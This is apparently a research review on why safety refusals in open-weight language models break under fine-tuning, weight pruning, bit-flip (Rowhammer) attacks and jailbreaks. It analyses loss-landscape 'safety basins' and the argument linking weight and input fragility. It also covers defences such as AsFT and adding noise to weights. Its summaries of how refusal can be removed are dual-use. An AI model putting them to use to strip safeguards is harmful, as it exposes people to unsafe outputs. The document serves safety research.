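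Results from newer models also complicate the original finding. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on harmless datasets for five epochs and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Safety usually worsened over the first one or two epochs and then recovered. Both models with eight billion weights finished about as safe as they began, one smaller model finished safer, and only the smallest, with one billion weights, finished less safe on average. Accuracy on the training task was generally highest at the end, so a developer would probably keep the last version. Qi and colleagues took their main measurements after one epoch, roughly when these newer models were least safe.

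Some apparent losses of safety in this study came from Llama Guard, the classifier that judged the answers. Two of the datasets trained models to answer with a single letter or word, and the Qwen models then answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Training that damages a model's ability to write can therefore be mistaken for training that damages its refusals. The conclusions also depended on which benchmark was used and whether the study measured harmfulness or refusal.

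Careful training can avoid much of the harm that seemed inevitable after the 2023 results, but perhaps not all of it. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that fine-tuning can preserve safety only to a limited extent while adding capability, and that the limits depend partly on how similar the data are. Kim and colleagues' residual rates are compatible with such a limit, but may also mean that nobody has yet found the best settings.

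The dispute matters mainly to well-intentioned developers. Kim and colleagues did not test explicitly harmful training data. They removed the effect of Qi and colleagues' obedient-persona examples by choosing better settings, but someone who wants a model without refusals has no reason to use those settings.

### How few weights does refusal depend on?

Fine-tuning usually changes many weights at once, so it reveals little about which ones matter. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that contribute to refusal and little else. They estimated each weight's importance for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions, then set to zero the weights that were important only for refusal.

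About 3% of the weights met that description, or some 200 million in a seven-billion-weight model. Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90% and only mildly affected the models' average accuracy across six ordinary benchmarks. The judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of the quality of the answers.

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time dividing the network's weight matrices into sums of simple matrices of rank one. Each of these responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. Removing about 2.5% of them, chosen to affect refusals and spare ordinary abilities, had a similar effect. A related edit, which removes a single refusal direction from the weights, is covered with the explanation based on internal directions.

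These results help explain why refusal can fail while mathematics and coding survive. If some weights serve refusal almost exclusively, an attacker can disable them without affecting much else. Wei and colleagues tried to protect a model by freezing those weights, but this helped only against minor fine-tuning. With somewhat more training, the other weights changed enough for the model to produce harmful answers. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, the weights that produce refusals are largely different from those that can be changed to bypass them.

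An attack on computer memory can break refusal by changing far fewer weights. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, found that flipping 5 to 25 well-chosen bits was enough in models from five open-weight families. Success rates were 80% to 98% when they assumed they could flip the bits they wanted, and 69% to 91% when they flipped bits in a real graphics card's memory with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by rapidly accessing their neighbours. The models kept their ordinary abilities.

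So few bits can matter because some of them control a number's scale. In a common 16-bit format, five of the bits encode a power of two, and flipping the highest of those can multiply or divide a weight by 65,536. Changing 25 weights out of several billion can therefore change the model substantially, and the number of altered weights is a poor guide to how far the model has moved in parameter space. The result shows that large changes to 25 weights can override refusal, not that the model stores refusal in those weights. Wei and colleagues' 3% result is better evidence of where refusal comes from, at least for Llama 2, because they only removed weights and added nothing.

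### Different training attacks do different damage

Many kinds of weight change make a model comply with harmful requests. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they break the same part of the model by comparing two of Qi and colleagues' attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One trains on explicitly harmful examples and the other on the obedient persona. Each used ten examples, and both raised the average harmfulness score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5.

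They divided refusal into three stages: detecting that a request is harmful, starting the answer with a refusal, and completing that refusal without adding anything unsafe. For the first stage they looked for a direction in the original model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones:

d = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests).

Projecting a new request's activations onto d gives a score for harmfulness. In both the original model and the persona-trained model, this score separated harmful from harmless requests well from about the 14th of 32 layers to the last. In the model trained on harmful examples, the score worked in the middle layers but became much less accurate after the 19th. This suggests that harmful training disrupted the signal before it reached the output, while the persona attack left the signal intact and worked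 by changing something else.

This is somewhat uncertain, because Leong and colleagues calculated d from the original model and applied it to the attacked ones. If harmful training had moved the signal to a different direction in the upper layers, the score would have become less accurate even though the information was still there. Either way, the two attacks had different effects inside the model.

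The attacks were more alike at the second stage. Both made words that usually begin a compliant answer more likely, and both lowered the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of typical refusal openings. Harmful training lowered them more, by an average of 7.0 compared with 3.9 for the persona attack. A drop of 7.0 divides a word's odds against an unaffected word by about 1,100, and a drop of 3.9 divides them by about 50.

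For the third stage, Leong and colleagues forced the attacked models to begin with a refusal and then let them continue. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the models produced unsafe content about half as often as they did with no forced opening. The persona-trained model was generally worse, although its internal signal of harmfulness was intact. Both attacks had therefore changed more than the first few words of the answer.

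Leong and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use the signal that survives in the middle layers to identify harmful requests even after either attack, without a separate safety classifier. This might help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and runs them on its own machines, but someone with a private copy could leave the monitor out.

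## Why random weight changes do little and chosen ones do much

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can end a model's refusals, yet adding random noise to all of its billions of weights can leave the refusals intact. The first of the three explanations is that refusals survive large weight changes in almost every direction of parameter space but fail after a small change in a few directions, and that harmful training moves the weights in one of those few.

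Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) set out this account in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, then revised it as *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. The revision changed the measured distances and one of the main findings, so it matters which version a claim comes from.

### Slices through parameter space

Nobody can plot a function of seven billion weights, so researchers plot slices of it. They pick a direction δ, move the weights along it, and test the model at each point:

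score(α) = J(θ + αδ),

where J is the score on a benchmark and α sets how far the weights move. Chen and colleagues give every δ the same length, √d, where d is the number of weights. A list of d random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 has almost exactly this length. At α = 0.003, a random direction therefore changes a typical weight by about 0.003 and moves the weights as a whole by a Euclidean distance of 0.003√d. (The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.)

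For the random direction, they draw each entry of δ from a normal distribution. For the worst-case direction, they search for the δ that most increases the loss at θ + bδ, where b is a fixed step size. The search repeatedly follows the gradient uphill and rescales δ so that it cannot simply grow longer. It may miss the true worst direction, so its result is a lower limit on how bad that direction is. The fine-tuning direction takes no search. It is the difference between the weights after and before training, stretched or shrunk to the common length:

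δ = √d · (θ_after − θ_before) / ‖θ_after − θ_before‖.

Chen and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, coding with HumanEval and refusal of harmful requests with AdvBench.

As the weights moved in a random direction, each score stayed nearly constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Different random directions gave almost identical curves. That distance depended on the model and the ability. In Llama and Qwen, refusal lasted as long as general knowledge, while coding was relatively fragile. In Mistral, refusal failed much earlier than general knowledge did. For Qwen2.5-7B, a statistical test showed with 99% confidence that the average safety score stayed at or above 0.9 out of 1 when noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 was added to each weight.

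Larger models also had wider basins. Among three Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion weights had the narrowest basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that large networks have so many more weights than they need that many nearby settings work equally well.

In the worst-case direction, all four scores in all three models had already reached their worst values at the smallest step plotted, so the curves overlap. Because Chen and colleagues rescaled each curve to make its worst point equal 1, the plot doesn't show how low each score fell.

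### Why dimension matters

The same set of weights can be robust to random changes and sensitive to chosen ones because the space has so many dimensions. Let g be the gradient of some loss at the trained weights. A short step δ changes the loss by about g · δ, which is the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. For a step of length r along the gradient, the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by about r‖g‖.

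Now take a random direction of length 1. The squares of its d entries add up to 1. Since a random direction favours no axis over any other, the square of its component along g averages 1/d, so the component itself is typically about 1/√d, and is as likely to be negative as positive. A random step of length r therefore changes the loss by about r‖g‖/√d, and the ratio between the two effects is

r‖g‖ ÷ (r‖g‖/√d) = √d.

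In two dimensions the ratio is only 1.4. With seven billion weights it is about 84,000.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a closely related formula, which puts the average size of the cosine between two random directions at √(2/(πd)). For seven billion weights, that is about one in 105,000. The probability that a random direction has a cosine of even 0.001 with a given gradient is less than one in 10^1,500. A researcher who tested a million random directions and found them all harmless would therefore learn almost nothing about the directions that training takes.

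The linear estimate predicts that half of all random steps lower the loss, so it cannot explain the basin's edge. Over longer distances, curvature also affects the loss. It adds on average r²/2 times the mean curvature over all directions for a random step of length r, and r²/2 times the largest curvature for a step of the same length in the most sharply curved direction. If no direction curves downwards, the ratio of the largest curvature to the mean can be anywhere from 1 to d. This ratio depends on the model, whereas the linear estimate's factor of √d applies to any smooth loss.

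The √d argument holds for a network that classifies photographs as well as for one that refuses requests, so it doesn't by itself explain why refusal should fail before other abilities. It compares the damage from a chosen step with the damage from a random one, but doesn't establish how large either is. Mathematics and coding have gradients too, so each must have some direction that would damage it quickly.

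Harmful training may do little damage to arithmetic because it minimizes the loss on compliant answers, and bad arithmetic does not reduce that loss. If the weights' effects on arithmetic are mostly unrelated to their effects on refusal, the direction of harmful training is almost random with respect to arithmetic, so the weights can move far in that direction without making arithmetic much worse. Wei and colleagues' finding that about 3% of Llama 2's weights serve refusal and little else is consistent with this explanation. Harmless training is harder to explain, because a direction unrelated to refusal should not affect refusal, yet training on Alpaca sometimes weakens it. Perhaps Alpaca's direction is related to refusal, since nearly every example in the dataset shows a model doing what it is asked.

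### How far training moves the weights

Chen and colleagues convert the basin's width into a distance by multiplying 0.003 by √d, which for Qwen2.5-7B gives about 251. They compare this distance with how far training moves the same model, but the two versions of the paper give very different figures.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance, first version | Distance, revision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise at the measured basin width | 251 | 251 |
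| Training on Alpaca, two settings | 37.87 and 100.87 | 0.25 and 3.14 |
| Training on harmful data | 26.91 | 0.071 |

In the revision, harmful training makes the model stop refusing after moving the weights a distance of 0.071, about 1/3,500 of the distance to the basin's edge. Spread evenly, that is a change of less than one millionth per weight. Staying inside the basin therefore gives no protection against an attacker who chooses the direction of the change.

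The figure of 3,500 depends on how gently someone trains the model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.000001 for harmful training in the revision and fifty times higher in the first version. At the higher rate, the weights moved about 380 times as far, so the learning rate probably wasn't the only difference. Even then, the harmful model ended up only a tenth of the way to the basin's edge. Both versions support the conclusion that refusal can fail deep inside the basin, but their estimates of how deep differ greatly.

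In both versions, harmful training also moved the weights less than harmless training did. In the revision, training on the harmless Alpaca data moved them 3.5 to 44 times as far as harmful training did. A monitor that raised an alarm only for large weight changes would flag the harmless customer and miss the attacker.

The first version also gives the distance between the chat model and the pre-trained Qwen model that Alibaba made it from, which helps to show how little the basin's radius means. That distance is 25.98, about a tenth of the distance from the chat model to the basin's edge. Moving the weights back along that line would undo all the training that turned a text predictor into an assistant, including its safety training, without leaving the basin.

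Models can also work well outside the basin. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate its own reasoning model, and the resulting weights lie 358.99 from their starting point, beyond the radius of 251 that Chen and colleagues assign to the model. This contradicts their statement that all common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but not the measurement of random noise. Training moved the weights in a carefully chosen, useful direction, and random noise of the same length would probably have ruined the model.

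These cases weaken the paper's practical advice, which is that "benign" fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities as long as it stays in the basin. Chen and colleagues use "benign" only for training on data similar to the original, and their example is an official Qwen model adapted to very long texts. It lies 152.06 from the original model, and scores along that line behave much as they do along a random one. They class Alpaca as "normal" fine-tuning, and found a narrower basin along its direction. A developer can't tell in advance which category a new dataset belongs to, so the advice comes close to defining safe training by its results.

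### Does harmful training follow the worst direction?

According to the revised paper, harmful training moves the weights in nearly the worst-case direction. Whether this explains the loss of refusal depends on what that direction is worst for.

The first version reported that ten steps of training on AdvBench destroyed all of Qwen's abilities, so that it answered every question with phrases such as "Sure, here is" and no content. This looked like the total loss of abilities at the worst-case cliff. In the revision, the same kind of training destroyed only safety.

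The difference in learning rates plausibly explains the change. AdvBench pairs each harmful request with only the opening words of a compliant answer. A model trained on these openings at a high learning rate could easily learn to produce them in reply to anything. At a lower rate, it may learn to start complying with harmful requests while otherwise behaving as before. If so, the first version showed the effects of bad training, and the revision is better evidence about a competent attack. Both versions also used AdvBench to test safety, so some of the measured damage could be due to memorisation. Memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause, because Qi and colleagues' attacks worked on requests that were absent from the training data.

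The revised result counts against the broad form of the claim, because mathematics should have collapsed along with refusal if harmful training followed the direction that destroys all four abilities. Harmful training could still follow a direction close to the worst one for refusal alone. In a sense it has to at first, because each training step moves the weights roughly against the gradient of the loss on harmful answers.

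The distances cannot settle how close to the worst direction it stays. Suppose the linear estimate held all the way. A random step of 251 and a harmful step of 0.071 would then do equal damage if the harmful step had a cosine with the gradient of

3,500 / 84,000 ≈ 0.04.

That corresponds to an angle of nearly 88 degrees. The real cosine is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the damage that curvature adds to long random steps. Still, in a space this large, a direction can be thousands of times worse than a random one and remain far from the worst. A rapid loss of refusal is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the worst direction. Measuring the angle between the attack's direction and the worst one would give much better evidence.

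The worst-case plot is too coarse to show what happens at the distances harmful training covers. For Qwen it runs to α = 0.03, a distance of about 2,500. The revision tabulates the random basin in steps of 0.0005, and if the worst-case plot uses the same spacing, its first point is 42 away from the trained weights. That is almost 600 times as far as the revised harmful training went (0.071), and farther than the harmful training in the first version too. The plot establishes that a bad direction exists and that the model is broken by the first point, but it doesn't show whether refusal fails before mathematics along the way.

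The slices along fine-tuning directions raise a similar problem because they extend the line from the original model far past the trained one. The first version's plot for harmful training also runs to about 2,500, more than 90 times the distance the training covered, so the damage near its ends occurs in models that nobody trained.

### Is the basin special to refusal?

Peng and colleagues had described a "safety basin" a year before Chen and colleagues. They tested four chat models: Llama 2 and Vicuna with seven billion weights each, a Mistral model of the same size, and Llama 3 with eight billion. Instead of adding the same amount of noise to every weight, they scaled a random direction separately for each layer i:

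δᵢ = (random direction for layer i, with length 1) × ‖θᵢ‖.

A value of α = 0.1 then changes every layer by 10% of its own length, which allows fairer comparisons between models whose weights differ in scale. They tested about 20 points along each line with 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase.

All four models kept refusing harmful requests while their weights stayed near the original values, but abruptly stopped refusing farther away. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Llama Guard 2, a classifier, as the judge, and when they used a different set of harmful requests. The region in which the model kept refusing, called the basin, was wider for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights than for the one with seven billion.

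Some of the failures were in fluent text, since Llama 2's ordinary writing stayed fluent until the noise reached about 40% of each layer's length. At −25% along one random line, the model solved a simple sum correctly and complied with a harmful request. At +25%, it still refused the request but said the sum didn't give enough information. Harmful training reliably removes refusal first, whereas these results suggest that random noise destroys abilities in no fixed order, though two prompts are weak evidence.

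Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety, but Chen and colleagues also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Peng and colleagues scored the altered Llama 2 on three MMLU subjects (algebra, American history and foreign policy). The scores changed gradually, and two were slightly higher a short distance from the original weights than at the original weights.

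Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. They grade the text a model writes, while Peng and colleagues' ability tests use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Those probabilities can shift without changing the text. Peng and colleagues judged safety from written answers, so when they compared safety with MMLU, the scoring method differed as well as the ability being tested.

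This explanation is convincing because basins appeared for all four abilities when Chen and colleagues scored written answers for each, while their probability-based scores fell smoothly. It also makes the basin less reassuring, since a model's refusal rate may stay perfect while the gap between its probabilities of refusing and complying shrinks. A developer who fine-tunes a model, tests it and finds every refusal intact could have removed most of that gap, so that the next customer's training or a mild jailbreak is enough to make the model comply. Measuring the probabilities alongside the answers would reveal the loss earlier.

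Peng and colleagues also tried to predict how well a model would withstand harmful training. Their measure, VISAGE, is the average share of harmful requests that a model still refuses as random noise shifts each layer's weights by up to half their original length. Llama 2 scored 85.32 out of 100 and Vicuna 73.26. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of 520 requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The ranking matched the prediction, but with only two models there was an even chance of that, and Llama 2 complied almost as often as Vicuna despite its higher score.

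Peng and colleagues describe harmful training as "dragging the model away from the safety basin". This is true of the slice in their figure, which runs through the trained model. In that slice, the basin ends where the model stops refusing, so a model that no longer refuses must be outside it. The basin found by changing weights in random directions is a different region, and Chen and colleagues' distances put harmfully trained models well inside it. Using one word for both regions can suggest that the attacker had to move the weights far. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, both of their models stayed almost fully safe. This is better understood as a change in the direction of training than as a reduction in how far the weights moved.

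The basin also depends on the prompt. One Mistral model's VISAGE score fell from 74.11 to 20.78 when Peng and colleagues removed its system prompt. Adding noise to the weights can also restore refusals. Four of six published jailbreak prompts against Llama 2 worked on the original weights, but those four worked less well on slightly altered copies of the model. Vicuna showed the same pattern. These jailbreaks seem to depend on the exact weights they were optimised for, so a random change stops the prompt from working before it damages the model. Peng and colleagues suggest adding noise to the weights before each answer as a simple defence, but expect attackers to respond by optimising a prompt against several noisy copies at once.

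### A narrow basin around the alignment direction

Changing a model's weights along a direction related to safety should have a different effect from changing them along a random one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two safety-related directions in *AsFT*. The alignment direction runs from a developer's base model to its safety-trained chat model. The harmful direction is the change that training on harmful examples produces. The researchers measured how far a model could move along each before its safety fell below a threshold.

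| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call the result a narrow safety basin because it is long in one direction and thin in the other. This is compatible with the wide basin that Peng and colleagues found, because their random slices would almost never include the harmful direction. The ratios are far below 84,000, but they don't test the √d argument because they compare harmful training with the alignment direction, which is not random.

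The paper's second claim, that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to alignment, is harder to accept. Yang and colleagues infer this from an average cosine of 0.00063 between the harmful and alignment directions, compared with 0.0085 between a random direction and the alignment direction. But Peng and colleagues' formula predicts a cosine of about 0.00001 for a random direction among seven billion weights, some 900 times smaller than the reported value. The reported random figure must therefore come from a calculation over much smaller groups of weights, or from something other than independent random directions. Compared with the predicted value, the harmful direction is closer to the alignment direction than chance would make it, though it is still almost perpendicular, as nearly every other direction is.

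This matters for the defence that gives the paper its name. AsFT adds a penalty to the training loss,

L_total = L_task + λ‖part of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction‖²,

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. In one test, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to classify news stories, using 1,000 examples of which 10% were harmful. Ordinary training left a model that gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of malicious requests. With the penalty, the rate was 4.0% and accuracy on the news task was the same, at 84.3%. When they penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, unsafe answers stayed common at every value of λ.

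They take this comparison as evidence that the alignment direction is a safe corridor. A simpler explanation is that the method may work mainly by keeping the weights close to where they started. If the alignment direction is one direction among billions, almost all of any update is perpendicular to it, so the first penalty restrains nearly all of the update and the second almost none of it. Lisa, a rival method that also limits how far the weights drift, left the unsafe rate at 16.8% in the same test, which counts against this explanation. But Lisa differs from AsFT in other ways, so a plain penalty on distance would be a cleaner comparison.

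Yang and colleagues also built a version for models whose base weights are unavailable. It estimates the harmful direction from harmful examples and discourages movement along it. Averaged over five dataset sizes, this lowered the unsafe rate from 14.8% to 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for the standard version. If a single harmful direction caused the damage, blocking it should have worked at least as well as the standard version. The gap suggests that training can produce unsafe behaviour along many directions, as Leong and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 also implies. There can be many such directions, but they can still be such a small share of all possible directions that random noise never moves the weights along one.

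## The argument that fragile weights imply fragile inputs

A sharp direction in parameter space could explain why a few steps of harmful training make a model stop refusing. It doesn't by itself explain jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged. Explaining both attacks also requires a reason why a model that fails after a small change to its weights should fail after a small change to its prompt. Chen and colleagues, who mapped the basin, offer a reason based on the model's first layer, the embedding matrix. They argue that any damaging change to this matrix has a counterpart in the input, because the two changes can produce exactly the same activations.

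### Two routes to the same vector

Let W be the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and let x be the one-hot vector for a token in the prompt, so that Wx is the token's embedding. An attacker can alter this embedding by changing the matrix or by changing the input:

(W + δW)x = Wx + δW·x

W(x + δx) = Wx + W·δx.

The later layers receive only the resulting vector, so if W·δx equals δW·x, the model gives the same output whether the input or the weights change. Suppose some small δW makes the model comply with a harmful request. If W can produce every output vector, some δx satisfies W·δx = δW·x, and feeding x + δx to the original model makes it comply too.

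Take a vocabulary of three tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a prompt that consists of the first token, so x = (1, 0, 0). Suppose a weight change shifts this token's embedding by (0.1, −0.2), to (1.1, −0.2). The input change δx = (0.1, −0.2, 0) has the same effect:

W·δx = 0.1 × (1, 0) − 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0 × (1, 1) = (0.1, −0.2).

Other input changes would work as well. The first two embeddings add up to the third, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to δx doesn't change the result. A real model has about 150,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions, which leaves far more freedom in choosing δx.

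The altered input is 1.1 times the first token's embedding minus 0.2 times the second's, and no text corresponds to that mixture. An attacker who has to use real tokens can replace the first token with the third, which moves the embedding by 1, or with the second, which moves it by about 1.4. The shift they need has a length of 0.22, so the smaller of these moves is still over four times too long. Both replacements also raise the second coordinate, whereas the weight change lowered it.

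### An idea from image classifiers

Chen and colleagues take the comparison from Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. Two people, Huanran Chen and Zeming Wei, worked on both papers. The earlier one compares two ways of training a network. Adversarial training looks for the small input change that most increases the loss on each example, and trains the network to do well despite it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does the same with a small change to the weights, and researchers designed it to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. In symbols, the two methods choose θ to minimise the averages of

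max L(x + δ, θ), over input changes δ no longer than ε

max L(x, θ + δ), over weight changes δ no longer than ρ.

Zhang and colleagues write out the two sums from the embedding argument for a single linear layer. They suggest that a network trained to withstand changes to either its weights or its inputs may also withstand changes to the other. They present this as an intuition and then test it. Their table of examples gives each network's accuracy on ordinary inputs and on inputs altered by a strong attack.

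| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, limit on each input value | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, limit on total length | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Training against weight changes made the network more robust to input changes, which were not part of its training. The protection was partial, since the attack still overturned about two thirds of the SAM network's correct answers, compared with about a tenth of those from the adversarially trained networks.

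Zhang and colleagues also analyse a toy classifier that can rely on one robust feature, which small input changes can't flip, or on many weak features, which they can. Adversarial training with input changes of size ε multiplies the classifier's relative reliance on the robust feature by η/(η − ε), where η is the average strength of the weak features. SAM with weight changes of size ρ multiplies it by only about 1 + 2ρ²/3. With η = 0.1, SAM needs a ρ of about 0.12 to match adversarial training at ε = 0.001, which is more than a hundred times as large. The ratio is only a rough guide because weights and inputs have different scales, and the researchers acknowledge that the analysis doesn't carry over directly to networks with several layers. Still, the analysis fits the table, in which SAM improves robustness much less than adversarial training does.

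*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* connects the two spaces differently. It examines whether the robustness of adversarially trained networks carries over better to new examples when their loss on attacked inputs changes little as the weights move. Such a link would concern how well robustness generalises, and would not show that fragile weights cause fragile inputs.

Zhang and colleagues found that making weights more robust also made inputs more robust. The claim about jailbreaks is that fragile weights imply fragile inputs, which does not follow from this result.

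### From the embedding matrix to real attacks

A trained model almost certainly meets the requirement that W reach every vector. W does so if it has full row rank, which for 4,096-number embeddings means that the vocabulary of 150,000 tokens includes 4,096 whose embeddings are linearly independent. Chen and colleagues call this condition full column rank, which is impossible for a matrix with more columns than rows. They may have been thinking of the layout common in software, where each token has a row. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, because they also state the correct condition, that W is "onto".

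A bigger problem for the argument is that the fragility may lie outside the embeddings. An embedding matrix of this size has 614 million weights, about 8% of an eight-billion-weight model, and a prompt of 20 different tokens uses only 82,000 of them. Moving a model in the worst-case direction changes all its weights, so its failure doesn't establish that it would also fail if only the embeddings changed.

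Fragile weights do not always imply fragile inputs. Suppose a model's output is s(e) + 1,000b, where e is the embedding of the input, s(e) always lies between −1 and 1, and b is a later weight that training has set to zero. Raising b by 0.01 shifts the output by 10, but no change to the input can shift it by more than 2. The implication might still hold for the language models people actually train, but showing this would require measurements of those models.

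Evidence from fine-tuning attacks suggests that much of their effect occurs after the first layer. LoRA usually modifies matrices in the later layers and leaves the embeddings unchanged, but it still removes refusals. Leong and colleagues found that the internal signal of harmfulness still worked in the middle layers after both of their training attacks, so neither attack can have worked by scrambling the embeddings so badly that the model no longer represented what the request was about.

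A weight change also does more than a change to one prompt. Since W can reach every vector, there is a matrix D with W·D = δW, and then

(W + δW)x = W(x + D·x)

for every token x. A change to the embedding matrix is therefore equivalent to a fixed rule for altering every token in every prompt. The rule applies to the words of the harmful request, to the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and to each token that the model writes and then reads back. Someone who adds a suffix changes none of these. The input change that matches a successful weight attack is thus a much more powerful intervention than an ordinary jailbreak.

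Real tokens also can't be varied as finely as fractional mixtures. In the revised paper, harmful training moved all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights by a combined distance of 0.071, so it can't have moved any one token's embedding by more than that. Most pairs of tokens in the same model are farther apart, and Chen and colleagues plot the distances between them on a scale that runs to 1.6. Replacing one token with another therefore usually changes the embedding much more than this training did.

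The size of a token swap also weakens the idea that jailbreaks exploit a model's sensitivity to small input changes. A text jailbreak moves the embeddings a long way, so it could succeed even if the model's output changes only gradually. Readable prompts that rely on persuasion change most of the tokens around a request, so there is no reason to treat them as small perturbations.

Attacks that optimise embeddings directly aren't limited to real tokens. They also don't need W to reach every vector, because the attacker can add δW·x to the embedding directly. The argument is correct for these attacks, but it establishes very little, because in every network, robust or fragile, editing the embedding table to move a vector has the same effect as moving the vector afterwards. The argument doesn't explain why the later layers respond so strongly to the movement.

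Chen and colleagues narrowed their claim in the revised paper, published at ICLR 2026. In the section on input robustness, they present the argument as a heuristic that concerns only the first layer, and they acknowledge the limits that tokenisation imposes. The abstract and introduction keep the stronger wording. People who cite the paper for the claim that weight fragility explains jailbreaks are therefore relying on a version of the argument that the paper's technical section doesn't defend.

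### Turning an input change into a weight change

Going from inputs to weights is easier. Let h be the activation that enters a layer with weight matrix W, and suppose a jailbreak changes it to h + δh. Define the weight change

δW = W·δh·hᵀ / ‖h‖².

Since hᵀh = ‖h‖², multiplying by the original activation gives δW·h = W·δh, and so

(W + δW)h = W(h + δh).

The layer with changed weights produces the same output from the original activation as the original layer does from the changed activation. The formula works for any matrix W of any rank and any nonzero h. The weight change has rank one, with h as its input pattern and W·δh as its output pattern.

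For example, let h = (3, 4) and δh = (1, 0), and let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The formula gives a matrix whose top row is (0.12, 0.16) and whose bottom row is zero. Multiplying this matrix by h adds 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 to the first coordinate, as intended. Multiplying it by (4, −3), which is perpendicular to h, adds 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The change therefore affects other prompts only to the extent that their activations overlap with h. To break refusal in general, an attacker would need a pattern that many harmful requests share.

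Converting a weight change into an input change can fail even in the middle of a network. In the second part of each Llama 3 8B layer, for instance, a matrix expands a vector of 4,096 numbers to 14,336. Changing the vector can move the output in at most 4,096 independent directions, while changing the weights can move it in any of the 14,336, so many weight changes have no matching input change.

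So every jailbreak has a corresponding weight change, and a model that can withstand every weight change up to some size can also withstand every input change whose corresponding weight change is no larger. Chen and colleagues use this form of the argument to try to turn a guarantee about weights into one about prompts. It is sound for a single activation and could be useful for defence. But they can't use it to explain why jailbreaks are easy, which was their question, because they would have to show that fragile weights lead to fragile inputs.

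The conversion is more complicated for real prompts because they have many positions. One weight change can match a different δh at each position if the activations there are linearly independent, but its rank may be as high as the number of positions. In the embedding matrix, this condition fails whenever a token appears twice. Changing that token's column moves both copies by the same amount, while someone altering the input can move only one.

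### Context as a temporary weight change

A jailbreak suffix changes the activations at later positions through the attention part of each layer. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derived a weight change that matches this effect. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, but their theorem applies to any text.

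Let C be the prompt, Y a part of it, and x the token at which the model is making its prediction. Write a for the output of the attention part at x when Y is missing, and a + δa for the output when Y is present. The second part of the layer begins with a weight matrix W. Removing Y from the prompt and adding

ΔW = W·δa·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W leaves the layer's output unchanged. This is the rank-one formula again, with δa as the effect of the text. Dherin and colleagues prove that, of all the weight changes that give W's output the same value, this one has the smallest length. If Y is an adversarial suffix, the theorem gives the temporary weight change that has the same effect as the suffix on that layer and that token.

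The theorem assumes that the vector a isn't zero and that the new weights reproduce exactly what W passes on to the rest of the layer. The second assumption may rule out smaller changes that produce the same final output in another way. Real transformers also add each part's input to its output, which requires updating a vector as well as the matrix. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any layer of a model and finds that the matrix update still has rank one.

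Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer that had learned to fit linear relationships from examples. Its outputs with the context matched its outputs with the replacement weights to about one part in a million. They also trained a model's weights on the same examples that appeared in its prompt, and found that the real updates pointed in much the same direction as the implicit ones. This second result matters more for the comparison between attacks, because the first only confirms the algebra. But it concerns small models and arithmetic, and the theorem does not imply that an adversarial suffix imitates harmful training. A direct test would be to compute the implicit updates of successful jailbreaks and measure their angle to the updates from harmful fine-tuning.

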